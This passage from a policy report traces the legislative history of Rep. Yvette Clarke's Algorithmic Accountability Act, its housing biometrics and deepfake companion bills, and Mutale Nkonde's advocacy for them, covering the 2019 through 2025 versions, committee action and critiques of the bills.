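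The larger change would require platforms to have a system for detecting deepfakes and the technical ability to label them. The FTC could take action against platforms that did not comply. The requirement was much closer to the labelling that Nkonde said her team had wanted in 2019. The House referred the bill to three committees, and that Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it.

Congress did act on sexual deepfakes that year, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act uses a different method. When a victim reports a sexual image published without consent, whether real or AI-made, the platform must remove it within 48 hours, even if it carries a label. The victim does not have to find the maker.

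The NO FAKES Act would extend removal to unauthorised digital copies of anyone's voice or likeness. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2026, and it cleared a Senate committee in June. It would protect platforms from liability when they remove unlawful copies, and the office of Rep. Salazar, one of its House sponsors, says the revised bill lets people contest a removal. EFF objects that platforms would still have reason to remove material before checking whether it is lawful, so anyone who disliked a lawful satire could get it taken down. Clarke's approach restricts speech less because a labelled fake can stay online, but removal is more useful to a victim of sexual fakes.

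### The housing bill

Clarke introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, H.R. 4008, on July 25, 2019, with Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. Gothamist's *Congress To Consider Bill Banning Facial Recognition From Public Housing* (2019) reported that tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-regulated complex in Brooklyn just outside Clarke's district, were fighting their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrances.

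The bill would have covered rental homes under four federal programmes: public housing, supportive housing for people with disabilities, supportive housing for the elderly, and Section 8 aid tied to particular buildings. Federal mortgage insurance or local rent regulation alone would not have brought a building under the ban. The bill would not have covered the tenants in Brooklyn unless their complex also received aid from one of the four programmes.

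U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* (2019) would have banned owners of covered buildings from using face recognition, or letting others use it, anywhere in the building or its grounds, starting one year after the bill became law. The ban also covered systems that identify people by their DNA, fingerprints, palmprints, irises or retinas, and systems that work at a distance, for example by analysing a person's voice or walk. It applied to owners, so tenants could still have unlocked their own phones with their faces.

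The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) would have had a year to publish a report on how owners had used these technologies over the previous five years. The report would have covered the technologies' purposes, their effects on residents, those residents' demographics and the likely impact of wider use on vulnerable communities.

The bill contained no penalty and no procedure for complaints. A discussion draft from October 2019, U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* (2019), had the same title and would have required HUD to respond to complaints and make owners comply. It also shortened the wait to six months and required owners to delete the data they had already collected, but it dropped irises and retinas from the list.

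There is less evidence of Nkonde's part in the housing bill than in the other two. The Council on Foundations' biography credits her with work on all three, and by April 2019 she had helped brief Clarke's office on face recognition. In her 2020 podcast interview, neither she nor the host mentioned the housing bill, but she did explain the problem behind it. She said developers often trained face recognition on people in or around their own laboratories, and so taught it that faces are white. The bill's sponsors shared that concern, and her contribution was most likely a briefing on it.

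The House bill gained 10 cosponsors, all Democrats, but ProPublica's *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* (2019) shows no major action after the day it was introduced. Cory Booker introduced a Senate version that autumn, according to EPIC's *Senator Booker Introduces Legislation Banning Face Surveillance in Public Housing* (2019). Clarke, Pressley and Tlaib reintroduced the House bill in 2021.

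Clarke's version of April 29, 2025, H.R. 3060, is weaker. The *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would ban the technologies only for surveillance or for uses that harm a tenant's fair access to affordable housing. A landlord could argue that a face scanner at the front door merely replaces a key, and a tenant who objected might have to show that it was used to watch people or that it shut some of them out.

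## How did the Algorithmic Accountability Act fare in Congress, and how did it change?

Clarke has introduced the Act in four successive Congresses, and no committee has voted on it. The sponsors rewrote it thoroughly in 2022 and have changed it less since.

### Why the 2019 bill stalled

The 2019 bill attracted 31 House cosponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on April 10, the day Clarke introduced it, and to the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce on April 11. It went no further. The Senate version stalled in the Commerce Committee. In October 2019 Wyden introduced a broader privacy bill, the Mind Your Own Business Act, which would also have required companies to assess their algorithms. It stalled in the Finance Committee.

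Nkonde blamed divided government, but she also gave two practical reasons on With a Side of Knowledge. Her team had to explain the science to each member before asking for a signature, which made it hard to win cosponsors. The team was also competing with a series of scandals, including the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, which the Justice Department released eight days after the bill was introduced. She said there were many panels and briefings in both chambers, but little chance to build relationships with individual members.

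Divided government explains why the bill did not become law, but Nkonde's practical reasons better explain why a subcommittee with a Democratic majority did not act on it, even though Clarke sat on the full committee. The 31 cosponsors amounted to roughly one in eight House Democrats, so Clarke had yet to win over most of her own party.

After all three 2019 bills stalled in committee, Nkonde turned to film and journalism to build the political will for Congress to act. Her news segment on shareholder activism over face recognition won a New York Emmy in 2021, and she then made a film about Afrofuturism and racism in technology. By March 2022 she was again arguing before Congress, this time for a new version of the Act.

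### What changed in 2022

Clarke, Wyden and Booker introduced the new version on February 3, 2022. It had grown from 15 pages to about 50, according to *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Mökander, Juneja and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the main differences.

| | 2019 bill | 2022 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems to assess | Any system that meets one of several high-risk tests | Systems used to make critical decisions |
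| Companies covered | Receipts above $50 million, data on more than a million people or devices, or any data broker | Similar size tests, plus an equity test of $250 million, for companies that use such systems; much lower thresholds for companies that develop them |
| Contents of an assessment | Four broad topics | A detailed list, including tests before and after a system goes into use |
| Reports to the FTC | None | Regular summary reports |
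| Information for the public | Only what the company chose to publish | A public repository of systems and an annual FTC report |
| New FTC staff | None | 50 in a new Bureau of Technology and 25 in enforcement |

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* from Senator Baldwin's office defines a critical decision as one that affects a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services. The FTC could add anything with a similarly significant effect on a person's life.

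The limit to critical decisions resolves New's complaint about the clothing shop that records its customers' gender, since planning floor space is not a critical decision. But it excludes some systems that worried Nkonde. The 2019 bill covered any system that systematically monitored a large public place, such as face recognition cameras in a stadium, while the 2022 bill would cover those cameras only if they contributed to a critical decision. Bail and sentencing are not on the list of critical decisions either, so Northpointe would probably not have had to assess its COMPAS score unless the FTC extended the list. In the press release *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2022), Clarke still promoted the bill as a response to algorithms that determine "even who goes to prison".

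Covering developers closes a large gap, because many employers and landlords buy software and may know little about the data behind it. Under the 2022 bill, a vendor with more than $5 million in average annual receipts might have to assess a hiring program it sells to large employers, and each large employer would have to assess how it uses the program.

An assessment would have to describe the process that the system replaces, document the data used to build and test the system, evaluate its performance and privacy risks, and cover how far consumers can contest a decision or opt out. Mökander and colleagues particularly liked the comparison with the old process, because human judgment has its own biases. The comparison partly addresses New's objection that the 2019 bill held algorithms to a standard that nobody applied to people, although a company would still not have to assess a human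 process that it never automated.

The reporting rules address the most serious criticism of the 2019 bill, that a company could finish its assessment and file it away. A company would send the FTC a summary report on each new system before using it, and a report every year after that. The FTC would publish an annual report on what it had learned, much as Kaminski and Selbst had suggested. The public repository would list key facts about each system, such as its data sources and any way to contest its decisions, but full assessments could stay private.

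### Gaps that the rewrite left

The invented hiring firm from the 2019 example used software that passed 30% of applicants from one racial group and 18% from another. Under the new wording, the firm would have to assess the software and report to the FTC, because employment is a critical decision. It would also have to check whether the software's performance differed by race, but Mökander and colleagues point out that the bill does not make clear what "performance" means. They give the example of a lender that approves the same share of applicants from every group but offers some groups smaller loans. If the hiring firm defined performance as how accurately the scores predict good work, it could report equal performance for both groups and never mention the pass rates.

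The bill requires these comparisons only for characteristics on which the company has information, so a firm might avoid comparing racial groups even more easily by no longer asking applicants about their race. That would defeat much of the purpose Nkonde described in 2020, which was to have companies test for harm to particular groups.

Mökander and colleagues also criticised the bill's scope. The bill would not cover government agencies, such as the local authorities that use software to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse or neglect. It was also unclear whether a large company could avoid the requirements by contracting out its decisions to a small one. They preferred the European Union's proposed AI Act, which applied the same requirements to companies of every size and helped small firms with the cost.

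The 2022 bill also kept some of the 2019 bill's soft wording. The instruction to consult outsiders "if reasonably possible" became one to consult them "to the extent possible". The duty to "reasonably address" problems became a duty to attempt to eliminate or mitigate likely serious harms. A company that could not complete part of an assessment could explain why in its records. Senator Baldwin's office defends this last provision because impact assessment is a new practice without settled standards. That is a fair reason for flexibility in the early years, but the FTC would have needed to check companies' explanations closely.

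### Who rewrote the bill

The three sponsors revised the Act after speaking with "dozens of experts, advocacy groups and other stakeholders", according to a release from Rep. Yvette Clarke's office. The release does not name any of them as drafters. It lists 16 endorsers, including Consumer Reports, EPIC, Color of Change and two individual experts, but not Nkonde or AI for the People.

She may still have been one of the dozens, since she had worked with Clarke's office for years and testified for the bill within four weeks of its introduction. A profile of her in Worth says that she "reintroduced it again in 2022", but only a member of Congress can reintroduce a bill. The evidence shows at most that she campaigned for the 2022 bill once it existed.

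### The hearing of March 1, 2022

The 2022 bill received a hearing, which the 2019 bill never did. The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce considered it alongside four other bills. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists four witnesses: Nkonde, as chief executive of AI for the People, and one each from Consumer Reports, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that Nkonde pressed in particular for the passage of the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

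She began her case with the feedback loop between past data and new predictions, which she had described two years earlier. The Wavelength's *Another Hearing On "Big Tech" But With Proposed Legislation* summarises her examples, which came mostly from the internet. She said bad actors were using targeted advertising to spread racist content and recruit the people who engaged with it. She also described a collection of images of Black people called "Meta Slaves", which sellers had offered as digital tokens on the marketplace OpenSea. She argued that Congress should pass the Act because such systems harm people in legally protected groups.

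These examples did not suit the bill very well, because recommending a post or selling an offensive image is not a critical decision. Maréchal (2022) noted the next day, in *Lawmakers are talking the talk on Big Tech accountability*, that the sponsors had made clear the bill would not cover systems for moderating social media. Hiring and lending would have been better examples, and Nkonde had used hiring in 2019.

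She also compared the bill's assessments to the testing of food and medicines, and called for access to source code. The comparison fits the 2022 bill better than the 2019 one, because under the 2022 bill the FTC would receive a report before a company used a new system, though the company would not need approval to proceed. The 2022 bill does not require companies to hand over source code. The FTC could probably demand it during an investigation under its existing powers, but the public would not see it.

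The Republicans objected to the Democratic bills as a group. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said they would reduce innovation, make services worse for consumers and entrench the largest companies, especially Google. He wanted one comprehensive privacy law instead of "one-off" bills. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the senior Republican on the full committee, said the United States had to lead in artificial intelligence and that Congress should study it in much greater depth before regulating it. She also wanted a review of how the FTC used its existing powers before Congress gave it more.

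Bilirakis's point about large companies has some merit, because an assessment's cost is a heavier burden for a small firm. The $50 million threshold protects most small businesses that only use these systems, but a young company selling hiring software could pass the $5 million threshold for developers quite early. Even so, Google and its peers would have had far more systems to assess. In *House Subcommittee on Energy and Commerce Hosts Less than Festive Parade*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute attacked two of the other Democratic bills in detail but only listed Clarke's. One of those two bills would have added 500 people to the FTC, compared with 75 under the Act.

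Maréchal's main criticism was that the bill would not apply to government agencies or nonprofits, though she added that it would cover the many tools they use that private companies develop. That reasoning applies to software that helps a nonprofit hospital allocate care, but less well to COMPAS, since detention is not among the decisions the bill lists.

The two parties hardly engaged with each other at the hearing. The Wavelength observed that members directed their questions almost entirely to their own side's witnesses. Mökander and colleagues thought the bill was unlikely to advance, and noted that public support for more regulation of large technology companies had fallen from 56% in April 2021 to 44% in May 2022. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 40 Democratic sponsors, including Clarke, and no Republicans. ProPublica gives 38 cosponsors, which makes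 39 sponsors with Clarke. The subcommittee never voted on the bill, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2023.

Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency throughout those two years, so divided government does not fully explain the Act's failure. They still needed ten Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the Act had no Republican support.

### Did the Act's language enter the 2022 privacy bill?

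According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile of Nkonde, the Act's language on building impact assessments into product design became part of section 207(c) of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152, that same year. Worth's profile makes a similar claim.

Nearly all of the Section 207(c) requirements described here have a counterpart in the 2019 or 2022 version of the Act. The largest holders of personal data would have had to assess algorithms that posed a consequential risk of harm, describing each algorithm's design, purpose, training data and outputs, and the steps they were taking to prevent harm, including discrimination in housing, jobs, education, health care and credit. Developers of algorithms used in consequential decisions would have had to evaluate the design before deployment. Companies would have sent the results to the FTC.

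The wording is mostly different, though. The privacy bill used "covered algorithm" and "large data holder" where the Act used "automated decision system" and "covered entity". It also limited the full assessments to companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on millions of people, a much smaller group. Section 207(c) called for an assessment of the algorithm's "necessity and proportionality" in relation to its purpose, wording that closely follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and seems to come from it.

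The Act could easily have influenced the privacy bill. Clarke was a member of the committee that handled both, and Nkonde had testified to its subcommittee less than four months before the privacy bill was introduced in June. But the European regulation could also have supplied the idea, and similar ideas had been circulating among privacy groups for years. It is reasonable to say that the privacy bill adopted the Act's approach, but doubtful that its drafters copied the Act's language. Nkonde did not connect the two bills in her remarks to the Senate forum in 2023, where she cited the privacy bill only for its limits on how much data companies may collect.

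The privacy bill got much further in Congress than the Act ever has. The full committee took it up on July 20, 2022, when Rodgers (2022), in *Leader Rodgers*, said Congress was closer than ever to national privacy protections. The committee approved it 53 to 2. The full House never voted on it, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's privacy law.

Rodgers and Bilirakis had both cosponsored it. In March they had opposed the Democrats' bills, but by July they supported mandatory impact assessments for some algorithms, as part of a bill that would also give companies a single national privacy standard. Republicans therefore did not oppose the Act simply because it required impact assessments. The Act offered them nothing in exchange, and its final section expressly left state and local laws in place.

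### The 2023 and 2025 versions

The sponsors reintroduced the bill on September 21, 2023. Wyden's Senate version had 11 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). Clarke's House version, H.R. 5628, began with at least 13. Both kept the 2022 bill's provisions on critical decisions and summary reports, and both expired in January 2025.

In her remarks to the Senate forum, Nkonde supported the 2023 version of the Act but urged Congress to go further. She wanted it to fund a class of civil servants who could interpret companies' assessments, and to set federal standards that AI systems would have to meet before they were allowed onto the American market. The Act's 75 additional FTC staff would partly meet the first proposal. The Act contains nothing like the second, which resembles the drug approval system she had used as a comparison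 since 2020.

In 2025 the House and Senate versions diverged. Wyden introduced S. 2164 on June 25 with seven Democratic cosponsors, and U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) has the same eleven-part structure as the 2022 bill. Clarke introduced H.R. 5511 on September 19. Its official title refers to "certain algorithms" instead of automated decision systems, and PolicySoup's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) describes it as regulating "covered algorithms". The privacy bill used that term, so Clarke's bill may have borrowed from it, just as the privacy bill may have borrowed from the Act in 2022.

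AI for the People was not listed as an endorser of the 2022 rewrite, but it endorsed the 2025 version, which publicly linked Nkonde to the Act more closely than in 2022.

Clarke's bill started with 21 cosponsors and had gained nine more by the end of August 2026, all of them Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). The House had taken no further action on it since referring it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan shows no action on Wyden's bill up to early September 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Congress is very unlikely to pass them before then, because Republicans control both chambers and neither bill has a Republican sponsor.
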